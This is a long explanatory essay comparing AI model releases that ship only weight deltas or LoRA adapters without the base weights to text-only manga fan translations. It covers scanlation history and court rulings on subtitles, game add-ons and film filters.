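# Releasing Only the Delta: Text-Only Manga Translations and AI Adapters Without Base Weights

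## Base weights, deltas and adapters

Some fan translators of manga have published only their translated text, which is of little use to readers without a copy of the comic. AI developers do something similar when they retrain an existing model and publish only the changes, called a delta. Users then have to obtain the original model themselves. For example, the research group LMSYS built the chatbot Vicuna on Meta's model LLaMA. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* says that the delta "cannot be used directly" and that users have to apply it to the original LLaMA weights.

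Withholding the original may keep it under its owner's control, or it may only leave access up to whoever else can supply a copy. Telling which requires knowing what a delta contains, which is mostly what must be added to the original to produce the modified version.

### Adding and subtracting weights

A language model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. Nobody can run the model without the weights. Most of them sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. For example, Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a "hidden size" of 4,096, according to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025). Text passes from layer to layer as lists of 4,096 numbers, so each layer contains several matrices with 4,096 rows and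 4,096 columns.

Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on conversations or mathematics problems, that changes how a finished model behaves. The model it starts from is called the base model, or "the base". The base may itself be fine-tuned, since many developers start from a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Write W for one of the base's matrices and W' for the same matrix after fine-tuning. Then

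W' = W + D

where D is the full weight difference, fine-tuned weights minus base weights. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, define their "delta parameters" in exactly this way. D has one entry for every entry of W, so a full weight difference takes up as much room as the model itself.

If a weight is 0.5000 in the base model and 0.5012 after fine-tuning, its delta is 0.0012. This is a realistic size, since Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002. Adding the delta to the base weight gives the tuned weight. Subtracting the base weight from the tuned weight gives the delta, and subtracting the delta from the tuned weight gives the base weight. Any two of the three therefore give the third, whether for one weight or seven billion, apart from small rounding errors that arise because computers keep only a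 few digits of each number. One alone doesn't determine the other two. For example, a delta of 0.0012 is as consistent with a base weight of −0.3 as with one of 0.5000.

If a developer publishes a delta and anyone publishes the complete tuned model, the base is public too, because subtracting the delta from the tuned model recovers it. The same is not true of comics. A letterer usually erases the Japanese before putting English into the speech balloons, so removing the English doesn't bring the Japanese back.

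A full difference is as large as the base, but most of it is redundant. Yu and colleagues showed this by setting a random share of the differences to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate. When they zeroed 90%, they multiplied the remaining differences by ten. A difference of 0.0012 thus has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.012, so its average is still 0.0012, and the errors roughly cancel across thousands of weights. The tuned models kept their abilities after losing 90% of the differences, and in some cases 99%. When the researchers instead deleted 10% of the tuned weights themselves, which include the base, performance collapsed, in some cases almost to zero. Yu and colleagues concluded that this kind of fine-tuning mainly unlocks what the base can already do. The method stops working after long further training on large amounts of new text, when the differences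 grow to around 0.03.

### Low-rank adapters

If so much of the difference is redundant, it makes sense to train something smaller from the start. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains to work with one particular base. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021).

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a sum of multiples of the others. The matrix with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18) has rank 1, because the lower two rows are the top row doubled and tripled. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives all nine entries, so six numbers are enough to store the matrix. In general, a matrix of rank r with d rows and k columns is the product of a matrix B, with d rows and r columns, and a matrix A, with r rows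 and k columns. When r is much smaller than d and k, B and A together hold far fewer numbers than their product.

LoRA puts such a product in the place of D:

W' = W + BA

Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base. In practice, a constant also sets how strongly the adapter acts. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula as W' = W + (α/r)BA, where the developer chooses α. The constant can be treated as part of B. It matters mainly because anyone who joins an adapter to its base has to use the same value.

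Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful changes to a model have low rank, though nothing guarantees this, and tested the idea. On GPT-3, whose matrices could have a rank as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. On RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, training 0.3 million weights with LoRA gave an average score of 87.2 across eight language tests, compared with 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million weights.

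Their small size made adapters easy to share. *Finetuning Llama2 with LoRA*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, adds a rank-8 LoRA adapter to Llama 2 7B. The combined model has 6,742,609,920 weights, of which 4,194,304 belong to the adapter. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the base model's roughly 6.74 billion weights take up about 13.5 GB. A full weight difference in the same format is just as large.

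The tutorial adapts two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, or 64 in total, and each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. A full difference for one matrix needs 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or almost 16.8 million. At rank 8, B and A need 8 × 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 together. The whole adapter therefore has 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 8.4 MB, which is about 1/1,600 the size of the base and small enough to attach to an email.

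The gap was even wider for GPT-3. Using rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB, though they noted that running the result still required the 350 GB model. Storing a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 GB because they share one base, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

Adapters have since become much smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained one with 13 weights, which occupies 26 bytes. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model whose weights the public can download, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, picks out the directions along which each of the base model's matrices acts most strongly. Fixed random matrices then mix these directions, and the 13 trained numbers set how much of each mixture to add to the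 original matrix. All layers can share these numbers.

The result depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. When the researchers trained the model on worked solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 weights. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training, in which case the 26 bytes draw on an existing skill more than they add a new one. Kulkarni and colleagues have since compared adapters ranging from a single trainable weight to tens of millions. For the smallest, they skipped the usual training and searched for good values by testing candidates on the running model.

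A TinyLoRA adapter depends on its base model more completely than a LoRA does. With a LoRA file alone, one can multiply B by A and see the change it would make to the weights. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, can't be turned into a weight change without the base, because the directions of that change come from the base's own weights.

### Files and merged models

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for download, describes in *PEFT checkpoint format* how the popular PEFT software library stores adapters. One file holds only the adapter's weights. A second holds the settings, such as the rank, and usually the name of the base. Like the line "to accompany volume 3" on a translated script, that name identifies what the user needs to fetch but doesn't provide it. Thinking Machines, an AI company that rents out a training service, gives its customers adapters in the same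 two-file form, without base weights.

A user who has both the base weights and the adapter can run them side by side, or can compute W + BA once, save the result and delete the adapter. This merged model runs a little faster and needs no other file, but it contains a full set of weights again, 13.5 GB for Llama 2 7B. Anyone who has kept the adapter can undo the merge by subtracting BA, which returns W, as Hu and colleagues point out. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documents commands for merging and unmerging.

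The format guide suggests storing the whole model when "the base model is not available to the users", and gives merging as the simplest way to do it. This is sensible engineering advice, but it means that publishing a merged model is most tempting when users cannot otherwise get the base, which is also when the base's owner may not want it distributed.

### Two meanings of control

An owner controls a base, in one sense, when people obey the owner's terms. For example, users must log in to Hugging Face and accept Meta's licence before they can download the Llama 2 weights, according to *Llama 2 (7B)*, a guide to running the model on AMD hardware. In another sense, an owner controls a base when the owner can limit who is actually able to run it.

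Once copies of a model circulate, its owner no longer controls who distributes it, even if the licence still applies. NousResearch's *Llama-2-7b-hf*, for example, is the same Llama 2 model, listed on the same website under another organisation's account. The folder includes a licence and a use policy, but Meta is no longer the only party that can hand the model out. Owners also cannot recall copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of advanced open-weight models, treats this as one of their basic risks, along with the ease of removing their built-in safeguards by further fine-tuning. After a public release, an owner can only rely on users to follow the terms. That can still count for a good deal, since a company with lawyers will probably keep to a licence that a hobbyist has never read.

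Releasing only a delta can comply with a licence without changing who has access to the base. If the licence forbids passing on the base, a developer who publishes a weight difference has kept to the terms, but everyone who already holds a copy of the base, from whatever source, can now run the new model. Conversely, a company that keeps a base on its own servers and lets nobody download it decides who runs it, even if no contract mentions the matter.

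### Three questions for every case

What a delta-only release achieves depends on whether the delta contains or reveals the base, who else can supply the base, and who decides whether the two may be combined.

Judging by the arithmetic, an ordinary weight difference or a plain LoRA probably does not contain the base, but some adapters include parts of it, sometimes because of an option in a settings file. Hugging Face's library lets a developer train certain layers directly and save them in full with the adapter. These layers are fine-tuned copies of the base's, and if fine-tuning moved their weights by only a few thousandths, they are nearly identical to the originals. Another option, PiSSA, initializes A and B with the strongest components of the base's matrices instead of random numbers and zeros, so the adapter starts as a piece of the base. Neither option would let anyone rebuild a whole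 model, but a release described as "only the adapter" may still include part of the base, so one has to check the file's contents before ruling that out.

The person who made a delta already has the base, but everyone else needs a source for it. The owner may give copies away, sell them, or refuse. Other people may pass on copies with or without permission. Anyone who has a merged model and the matching delta can also recover the base by subtracting the delta. If the base is a free download, leaving it out of the release saves disk space and may satisfy a licence, but it hardly limits who can use the result. If only the owner has a copy of the base, nobody else can use the delta.

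Anyone who has both the base weights and the delta can combine them on a home computer, with one addition per weight, without telling anyone. The owner of the base weights may still forbid this in a licence, and a court may have to rule on whether the owner had that right. If the base weights never leave the owner's machines, the owner has to load the adapter and can decline to do so.

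## Manga translations released as text only

Fans first published manga translations as scripts, which a reader could print and read beside the open Japanese volume. The editions that most readers know today came later and have the English already in the speech balloons. Fans call these editions scanlations, from "scan" and "translation".

### From a raw to a finished page

According to *Scanlation Process*, a page on the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, a scanlation starts when a "raw provider" takes the pages out of a printed Japanese magazine and scans them at high resolution. These scans are called the raw. A translator writes out the dialogue in English, normally in a text file organized page by page. A cleaner turns the greyish newsprint into proper black and white and erases the Japanese, and a typesetter puts the English into the empty balloons.

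Cleaning and translation can happen at the same time, and a group can finish a 20-page chapter in about three days, according to Kataoka's *When Manga Fans Become Pirates*. Fabretti's *The Use of Translation Notes in Manga Scanlation* (2016) cites a reported 30 hours of work per chapter, usually shared among several volunteers.

A text-only release consists of the translator's file, with no cleaned or typeset pages, so one person who reads Japanese can produce it alone. According to Fanlore's *History of Scanlation*, many people released translations this way in the early years of online scanlation, and most attempts to put English on the pages were done crudely in Microsoft Paint.

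Text was also much faster to send. Around 1999, a site called The Ultimate Manga Download Archive offered a little over 75 MB of comics, which was a lot at the time, according to UK's Original Manga Magazine's *History of Scanlation* (2014). The whole archive would have taken about three hours to download over a 56-kilobit-per-second home modem. The dialogue of one chapter, perhaps 7 KB, would have taken one second. Fans therefore had a good reason to publish text alone before any of them worried about licences.

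### Scripts of the 1990s

By 1993, enough scripts were circulating to need an index. *The Rec.Arts.Manga Frequently Asked Questions List* (Pearl, 1993) was written for a manga discussion group on Usenet, a network of public message boards. It directed anyone looking for scripts or synopses to the FTP Script List, which Kenneth Arromdee maintained and posted to the group every month. People could download the listed files by anonymous FTP, which didn't require an account on the server.

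Fans could get a script in seconds, but the comics themselves took more effort. Pearl's companion resource list included two Japanese bookshop chains with American branches, Kinokuniya and Asahiya. Fans who lived far from these shops could order by mail from Kinokuniya, but a contributor warned that delivery took three or four months by sea, or five to six weeks by air for 20% more.

Some volunteers divided up the work on long series. Pearl (1998), in *Manga Resources*, listed separate mailing lists for people translating *Maison Ikkoku* and *Marmalade Boy*. People who only wanted to watch were also welcome on the *Maison Ikkoku* list.

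One fan, Jason Satoru Doyama, worked on both text-only and illustrated manga translations. The American publisher Viz began selling *Ranma ½* in English in 1993 but released new chapters very slowly. In June 1996 Doyama started The Ranma ½ Project, a site with translated scripts of chapters that would otherwise have taken years to reach the United States. He also helped run projects for *Dragon Ball* and *Kimagure Orange Road* that placed the English text over images of the pages. Both closed after warnings from Viz, according to the UK's Original Manga Magazine. The *Ranma* site also eventually disappeared, for unclear reasons, and a successor replaced it. Viz may have objected more to the pictures than to the words, but three projects are limited evidence.

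Anime fans used scripts in the same way. In 1990 and 1991, students at the University of California, Berkeley published *Ä-ni-mé*, a journal of English scripts and episode summaries. Readers followed the scripts while watching untranslated videotapes recorded from Japanese television, according to Fanlore's *Ä-ni-mé* page. The editors always asked the rights holders for permission first, and when a company refused, they printed a synopsis or nothing. Fuji Communications, for example, let them print scripts for the *Ranma ½* series.

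### What translators did when a publisher bought the rights

Early scanlators had a rule that they would stop work on a series once an English-language publisher had licensed it. According to Anime News Network's encyclopedia entry *Scanlation*, other fans tolerated a scanlation only if its makers withdrew it upon licensing or when the copyright holder asked. Kataoka describes an unspoken agreement with publishers to delete the scanlated chapters.

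According to a May 2005 comment on a Wikipedia talk page, "ethical" translators switched to releasing only text once a series was licensed, and some published only summaries because they feared that somebody would add their scripts to scans. A talk page is a weak source, since anyone can post there without evidence, but other sources support parts of this account.

The fear of misuse has the strongest support. Most scanlators consider it highly unethical to typeset another person's script without approval, according to Fanlore's *Scanlation Ethics*. Some translators only want to be told and credited. Others disapprove of scanlations altogether and abandon a translation if they find that someone has used it for one.

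The closest match for the switch to text comes from anime. In July 1999 Anime News Network's *Fansubber Update* (1999) reported that Sony had asked fans not to circulate subtitled copies of a *Rurouni Kenshin* video series. Tsunami Fansubs offered its script for download instead. The news item described sharing scripts for personal use as "always acceptable", but it is unclear whether Sony had agreed to that or the fans had decided it themselves.

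No manga group is known to have made a comparable statement. Fanlore and Kataoka both describe scanlators dropping licensed series or taking them down, but neither mentions a move to text. Doyama published scripts of a licensed series because Viz was slow, and nothing suggests that Doyama had switched from scans to text. The talk-page account probably describes what some translators did rather than a rule that groups generally followed.

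In December 1998 Hank Liao asked on Usenet whether a web page with translated manga text and no pictures would violate copyright (Liao 1998, *Q*). Anthony Bryant, a writer and former magazine editor, replied that it would, unless the owner gave permission in advance. François Jacques, who adapted manga for French publishers, saw no harm in text without drawings if nobody had yet bought the translation rights for the country. By his reasoning, a licence was a reason to stop publishing text, but the translators in the talk-page account started publishing it at that point. Courts have since ruled on translated text in cases about subtitles.

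The translators who did switch to text-only releases had a plausible reason. A script competes less directly with the official edition than a finished scanlation does, because a reader who wants the pictures still has to get the book from somewhere. But a script also gives a typesetter the part of the job that requires Japanese. Once raws (scans of the untranslated pages) were easy to find, anyone with image-editing software could add the text and make the scanlation that the translator had chosen not to make.

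### MangaHelpers and the supply of raws

Scanlators went from releasing 15 or 20 chapters a day in the early 2000s to as many as 100 by 2009, according to Fanlore. Many groups raced to release the same few series from the magazine *Weekly Shonen Jump*. The magazine officially came out on Mondays, but subscribers and large bookshops in Japan often had it a couple of days early, so scans were generally online by Friday night in the United States.

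Older groups had shared raws more carefully. Some gave them to other groups, for instance to translate into another language, on the promise that nobody would post the Japanese version publicly. They reasoned that Japanese speakers could already buy it. Such a promise works among people who know each other and care about their reputations. It did not bind the new raw providers, some of whom put their scans on sites where anyone could take them.

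MangaHelpers, a website founded in 2005, made it easy to combine the separate pieces of a translated chapter. Users could upload a raw, a script or a set of cleaned pages and leave the rest to others. A translator might release only text, and somebody else could take the raw from the same site, paste in the English and publish the chapter without belonging to a scanlation group or speaking to the translator. Users still released deltas separately, but this no longer kept people from getting the rest of the chapter.

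Scanlators were also increasingly ignoring the rule about licensed series. Older scanlators left, and Fanlore reports a sharp rise in scanlations of series that already had an English publisher. In June 2010, Kurt Hassler of the publisher Yen Press complained that scanlators no longer removed their translations when a book was licensed. He told *Publishers Weekly* that some sites carried scans of the official English editions, including the copyright notices. The blogger luxken27 reposted the article in *OneManga being shut down; other "aggregate scanlation sites" to follow*.

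That month a coalition of Japanese and American publishers threatened to sue 30 scanlation sites. The administrators of MangaHelpers believed their site was one of them and began to close it within days, according to CBR's *Scanlation site shuts down following legal threat from manga publishers*. Manry's *Manga Aggregator to Close as OpenManga Plans Launch (Updated)* reported that they stopped users from uploading or linking to raws and scanlations, and limited access to the existing library to scanlators who needed to back up their own work. *Inside Scanlation*, Leavitt's (2010) review of a fan-written history of the same name, confirms that the site removed its entire archive of comics.

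The administrators did not list text translations among the things they had disabled, and the translations seem to have stayed. On 11 June the site's staff announced a new platform in *OpenManga* (Nimloth, 2010). In the comments, a user asked what would become of MangaHelpers, "which now stands only for translations". The remark is not a statement of policy, but it is consistent with the administrators' list. Staff were still posting news on the site in March 2016, despite the earlier announcement that it would close.

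If so, MangaHelpers had gone back to releasing only the delta. This did little to restore the publishers' control, because finished chapters were available elsewhere. Manga Fox, another of the large sites, announced on 17 June that it had removed several hundred titles, but its listings showed a new chapter of *Naruto* on 18 June and one of *Bleach* a week later. *Manga Aggregator Site Hosts Removed Scans Again* (Manry, 2010) reported that by October the site was again hosting series it had taken down.

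The publishers continued to target images. Kataoka reports that in the summer of 2014, a campaign by Japanese publishers, animation companies and the economy ministry got 168,112 scanlations deleted from 184 websites. In November 2015, Kyoto police arrested four men on suspicion of digitizing and distributing pages of *Weekly Shonen Jump*. The pages allegedly reached readers abroad through the scanlation site MangaPanda, according to a statement by VIZ Media (2015). Arrests like these target the supply of scanned pages, the base that a text-only script depends on. That the publishers ignored scripts does not necessarily mean they approved of them, since the sites that drew millions of visitors offered images.

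### Fan translation in 2026

According to Fanlore, most scanlators now keep working on a series after it is licensed and ask readers to buy the official release when it appears. Translators still normally write a script, but readers usually see it as part of a finished page.

Some fan translators work with permission. Comipo, a Japanese service, lets rights holders open their works to registered fan translators and sells the translations after native-language staff check them, according to its *Regarding translated works*. MangaHelpers had hoped to do something similar with OpenManga, where artists would approve or reject translations of their own work. In such arrangements, the owner gives the translator the original and sells readers a complete translated edition, so neither has to find an untranslated copy.

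Readers can also use software instead of a human translator. It can find the speech balloons on a scanned page, recognize the Japanese text, translate it and print the English over the original. Drawn sound effects and handwriting are harder, and even Comipo warns customers that its system may leave some of both untranslated. Fans have long looked down on machine translation. In a 2015 argument quoted on Fanlore about who might take over an abandoned novel translation, one fan asked whether the newcomer was a real translator or "a MTL".

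A reader who accepts the quality of machine translation needs only the raw pages and can make a script when needed, so nobody has to release one. A translator who withdraws a script in protest can no longer keep the English from readers who have the pages. Any remaining control over access lies with the people who supply the raws and the publishers and police who pursue them.

### Whether readers had to own the original

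Readers could use the text-only manga scripts of the 1990s without buying the comic, as long as they could see its pages. The scripts were plain text on public servers, and anonymous FTP gave uploaders no way to check for proof of purchase. Text-only releases are sometimes defended on the ground that they work only for people who have bought the comic, but this was not true of those scripts.

Even when originals were hardest to get, readers could use a script without a legitimate copy. Pirate publishers in Taiwan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Thailand sold translated manga more cheaply, with poorer printing, and these copies often reached Chinese bookshops abroad. Pearl's 1993 guide recommended them to readers who knew no Japanese anyway. An English script works just as well beside a pirated Chinese edition, because the pictures are the same. The readers of *Ä-ni-mé* likewise depended on tapes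 of television broadcasts, often watched at club meetings where one copy served a whole room.

Scarcity helped the publishers for a time. If the nearest alternative to the official Japanese volume was a trip to a Chinese bookshop, many fans who had a script probably ordered the volume. But this effect depended on the market, and the script's author could not sustain it once scans were free.

Later sites relied on asking readers to support the official release. A scanlator quoted in HackerNoon's *Manga scanlation communities are against unleashing enmity* said that groups always did this. MangaDex, a large scanlation site, linked to shops that sold the English edition and sometimes the Japanese one. Some readers no doubt followed the links, but they could read the chapter without doing so.

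Translators had somewhat more power over other fans. They could refuse to let a group typeset a script and stop translating if somebody did it anyway, which mattered when few people could take over. A translator might use the same threat against a scanlator who failed to give credit. This protected translators' say over their own work but gave the publisher no say over who read the comic.

### How a script differs from a model delta

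A script can be read without the comic, whereas the Vicuna delta is useless without LLaMA. Someone who has never seen a page of *Ranma ½* can learn from Doyama's scripts who the characters are, what they say and roughly how each chapter ends. The scripts leave out the drawings and any jokes or fights without dialogue, but they contain much of the story. Releasing only the text therefore still gives readers part of what the publisher sells.

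A script also replaces the original words, whereas a model delta records amounts to add to existing numbers. Kataoka notes that when a piece of armour hits an enemy's face in the first chapter of *Fullmetal Alchemist*, the official English edition replaces the sound effect "gain", written in Japanese characters, with "CLONG".

A script therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the original. Pearl describes how, after complaints from parents, the publisher of *Video Girl Ai* reissued the fifth volume with two pages removed and a blank leaf inserted near the front, so that the page numbers of the two editions disagreed until page 20. Anyone using a script for the other edition would soon have noticed that the lines didn't fit the pictures, and could have turned a page to find the right place. By contrast, a computer that adds a weight difference to a base adds each number to the one in the same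 position. If someone has rearranged the base's weights, the addition still runs, but it combines numbers that don't correspond.

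## Subtitles, game patches and film filters before the courts

Courts in Sweden and the Netherlands have ruled that publishing film subtitles without permission violates copyright, the same view Anthony Bryant took of manga scripts. American judges have ruled on other additions that customers combine with a copy of the original, such as extra computer game levels and filters that skip parts of a film. Some of the companies selling them won and others lost.

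American copyright law gives a work's owner the exclusive rights to reproduce it, distribute copies, perform it in public and prepare "derivative works", such as translations, sequels and film versions. Someone who distributes only changes hasn't copied the whole original, but may still have made a derivative work without permission. It can also be unclear who made the finished version, since the customer usually combines the changes with the original at home.

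### Subtitles

A subtitle file is a text file that lists each line of dialogue and when a video player should show and remove it. Viewers have to supply the film, so a website can offer subtitles for thousands of films without storing any of them. Steenmeijer reported in *Subtitles Website Shut Down* (2004) that the Dutch site ondertitels.nl had subtitles for over 5,000 films, which people could use with pirated copies. Dutch investigators closed the site at the urging of BREIN, a foundation that fights piracy for the entertainment industry. BREIN said the site had more than 40,000 visitors a day.

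The best-documented prosecution took place in Sweden. Eugen Archy started Undertexter as a high-school project. Users uploaded their own translations of film and television dialogue to the site. Police seized its servers in summer 2013, after pressure from Hollywood film companies. Archy said the site's users saw nothing illegal in giving away their own interpretation of what the characters said.

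Undertexter held millions of subtitle files, but prosecutors built their case on 74 films. According to TorrentFreak's *Founder of Fan-Made Subtitle Site Convicted for Copyright Infringement* (2017), prosecutors seem to have chosen these films to make the case as strong as possible, since many were not on sale in Sweden at the time. A Swede who downloaded subtitles for one of these may well have been watching a pirated copy.

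The Attunda District Court convicted Archy in September 2017, rejecting the defence's argument that a film consists of picture and sound and that subtitles are an extra. Archy received probation and had to give up 217,000 kronor (about $27,000) of the site's income from advertising and donations. The subtitle files contained no frames or recordings from the films, but they reproduced the actors' dialogue in Swedish, and dialogue is also part of a film.

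On appeal, Archy argued instead that subtitles are creative works in their own right. The Svea Court of Appeal accepted this only in part. According to TorrentFreak's summary of the 2018 decision, paraphrase and parody might be allowed, but a pure translation depends entirely on the rights in the original. The judges also found that Archy had acted intentionally, because they thought it "inconceivable" that someone who ran the site and did some of the translating didn't know the subtitles came from copyrighted dialogue. They upheld the conviction and the probation. The payment also stood, according to Techdirt's *Founder Of Fan-Subtitle Site 'Undertexter' Loses Copyright Infringement Appeal*, which objected that Archy had given the translations away for free.

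After BREIN forced several subtitling groups to retreat, some fans in the Netherlands responded by setting up the Free Subtitles Foundation. They took BREIN to court after raising $15,000 over two years for the case, according to TorrentFreak's *Fansubbers Take Anti-Piracy Group BREIN to Court*. Their lawyer, Camiel Beijer, wanted the Amsterdam District Court to decide whether only a film's maker may create and publish subtitles for it, and to review how BREIN had treated people who did so without permission.

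In April 2017 the court rejected all of the foundation's claims. According to TorrentFreak, the court held that creating and distributing subtitles both require the copyright holders' permission. The foundation had hoped to protect subtitlers from BREIN, but BREIN could now use the judgment against them. BREIN's director, Tim Kuik, said that organized groups were taking films from illegal sources and adding illegal subtitles for Dutch viewers. BREIN also regarded free subtitles as unfair competition for new legal film and series services.

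Under these rulings, a subtitle file made without permission was unlawful, apparently regardless of whether the viewer played it with a purchased DVD or a pirated download. The same reasoning would probably cover a text-only manga script, which is also a direct translation of someone else's dialogue.

### Cheat codes and extra levels

Two cases about games show how much can depend on what the changes contain. The United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, decided both.

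The Game Genie plugged in between a Nintendo console and a game cartridge. Its maker, Lewis Galoob Toys, distributed the device and a book of codes, while players supplied the console and the game. Some of the bytes that a cartridge sends to the console set features of the game, such as a character's strength or number of lives. When a player entered a code, the Game Genie blocked one of these values and sent a different one. It could alter up to three features at once and left the data in the cartridge unchanged, so the effect ended with the session. The device worked with more than 150 games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Grants Game Genie's Wish*.

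Nintendo argued that the altered pictures on the television screen were derivative works. The court ruled for Galoob in May 1992. In *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.*, Judge Farris (1992) wrote that a derivative work must incorporate the protected work in some "concrete or permanent form". The Game Genie didn't contain any part of a Nintendo game and couldn't produce a picture without one. Nintendo pointed out that customers had created a $150 million market for the device, and argued that they would hardly have done so if its effects were too fleeting to count. Farris replied that there is also a market for kaleidoscopes, and that pointing one at a painting does not necessarily create an unlawful derivative work.

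Farris distinguished the Game Genie from two earlier products whose sellers had lost in court. One company had cut pictures out of an art book and mounted them on ceramic tiles, which contained the artworks and replaced sales of the book. Another had sold a chip that sped up the arcade game *Galaxian*, but it copied most of the original chip and replaced it. The Game Genie contained no part of any game and did not reduce the demand for cartridges.

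The court also considered whether Galoob would be liable if the altered pictures were derivative works. Nintendo had accused Galoob only of helping players to infringe, so its claim depended on whether the players themselves were infringing. The judges concluded that the players were making fair use of the games. Fair use is an American exception to copyright that allows some unauthorized uses, depending on their purpose, the kind of work, how much of it someone takes and the effect on its market. The players had paid for their games and were altering them for fun at home, and Nintendo had no plans to sell altered versions itself.

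Six years later the same court ruled against a company that had also left the original game out of its product. *Duke Nukem 3D* was a shooting game that came with a program for building new levels. Its publisher, FormGen, encouraged players to post their levels online. The software distributor Micro Star downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a CD named *Nuke It*. Buyers needed *Duke Nukem 3D* to play them.

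The game had an engine that ran the program, an art library that held the pictures, and a "MAP file" for each level that listed which pictures belonged where. Micro Star sold only MAP files. In *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc*, Judge Kozinski (1998) compared the arrangement to painting by numbers. The MAP file is the numbered outline, which can call for blue in section 565 but contains no paint, while the art library is the palette and the engine is the painter.

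A lower court had relied on the Game Genie ruling to find that *Nuke It* was not a derivative work. On appeal, Micro Star argued that the pictures on the screen had no permanent form and that its files contained none of FormGen's artwork. Kozinski rejected both arguments.

Kozinski found permanence because a MAP file describes a level in exact detail and is itself stored on a CD, much as sheet music describes a melody. The Game Genie's codes, by contrast, only changed a few values in a display that the cartridge otherwise determined. The comparison with sheet music is a little loose, since what appears on the screen also depends on where the player walks, though sheet music leaves things to the performer too. How much of the finished result the added file determines is a matter of degree, and Kozinski did not say how many Game Genie codes it would take to make a level.

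Kozinski thought that Micro Star, in pointing to the missing artwork, had misunderstood what it was accused of taking. Besides the pictures, FormGen owned the story of Duke, a muscular commando who roams a ruined Los Angeles shooting aliens, and therefore the right to make sequels. The new levels were new stories about Duke, so they infringed just as an unauthorized novel about him would, even one without illustrations.

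In a footnote to the opinion, Kozinski observed that the MAP files worked only with *Duke Nukem 3D*. If another game could use them to tell the story of "a mousy fellow" who kills saltshakers with paper clips in a beige maze, he wrote, they would not incorporate FormGen's protected expression. Read literally, the footnote means that a stranger could make the files on Micro Star's CD lawful, without changing them, by writing a new game that uses them. Kozinski may have meant only that the files would be lawful when used with that game. The court did not need to settle the question because no such game existed.

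Either way, the footnote fits poorly with a common defence of distributing only changes, that they are useless without the original. Farris counted this in Galoob's favour, calling the Game Genie "useless by itself". In Micro Star's case the same dependence counted against the company, because files that worked only with *Duke Nukem 3D* could contain only stories about Duke. The cases differed because a level has a story of its own, while a code that makes Mario run faster does not.

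Micro Star also lost on fair use. It asked the court to consider the players' use, as in the Game Genie case, but FormGen had accused Micro Star itself of infringing, not just of helping players infringe. Micro Star sold the levels for profit and had drawn heavily on a work of fantasy. Kozinski held that only FormGen could decide whether to enter the market for more levels, so whether it planned to do so made no difference.

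The players who built the levels were in a better position, because FormGen's licence let them share their work as long as they gave it away. Kozinski thought the company might have abandoned its exclusive right to distribute new levels for free, though not its right to make money from them. The ruling was provisional, because FormGen had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops sales before a full trial, and only had to show that it would probably win.

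### Film filters

Film filters, which remove content rather than add it, have had their own law in the United States since Congress passed the Family Movie Act in 2005. The Act allows a household member to skip or mute "limited portions" of a film playing at home, or to have someone else do so. It also allows companies to make and sell technology for this purpose. The film must come from an authorized copy, and the technology must not create a fixed copy of the altered version, meaning one saved in lasting form, such as on a disc.

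The law lets viewers skip any kind of content, from love scenes to closing credits, whether or not the company selling the filter earns a profit. Congress set no maximum length for the skipped material. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005* (2005), removing 20 minutes from a 100-minute film would easily count as limited, even if this took out every violent scene.

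Congress acted while several companies that offered cleaned-up films were in a Colorado lawsuit with a group of studios and directors, including Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese. In June 2004 the head of the US Copyright Office had told Congress that some of the companies should not be liable but that others appeared to be breaking the law. Some members of the House opposed the bill because they thought it took sides in a private dispute.

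The bill's supporters had ClearPlay in mind. The company sold a device that played a customer's own DVD, and it distributed the time codes that the device used to skip some scenes and mute some words. The device never copied the film or broke the disc's encryption, according to Thompson Coburn, a law firm that later filed a brief for ClearPlay. After the law passed, the studios dropped their claims against the company.

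CleanFlicks, a Utah company in the same lawsuit, sold and rented discs of films with similar cuts already made. It copied a whole film onto a computer, getting past the disc's copy protection, and removed sex, nudity, swearing and gory violence, sometimes by cropping the picture or covering part of it with a black bar. It then burned the edited film onto new discs. CleanFlicks required buyers to purchase an original disc with each edited one, and it bought an original for every edited copy it rented out. Another company, Family Flix, disabled the original disc and usually packed it in the same case as the edited one.

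The companies argued that the studios therefore lost nothing, and perhaps gained sales to families who would never have bought the uncut films. Judge Matsch (2006), in *Clean Flicks of Colorado, LLC v. Steven Soderbergh*, saw "superficial appeal" in this argument but rejected it. Buying a disc allows the owner to use or resell that disc, but not to copy it. Copyright also gives studios a say over the content of their films and the audience they want to reach, regardless of sales. The studios hadn't asked for damages, but the judge ordered the companies to stop.

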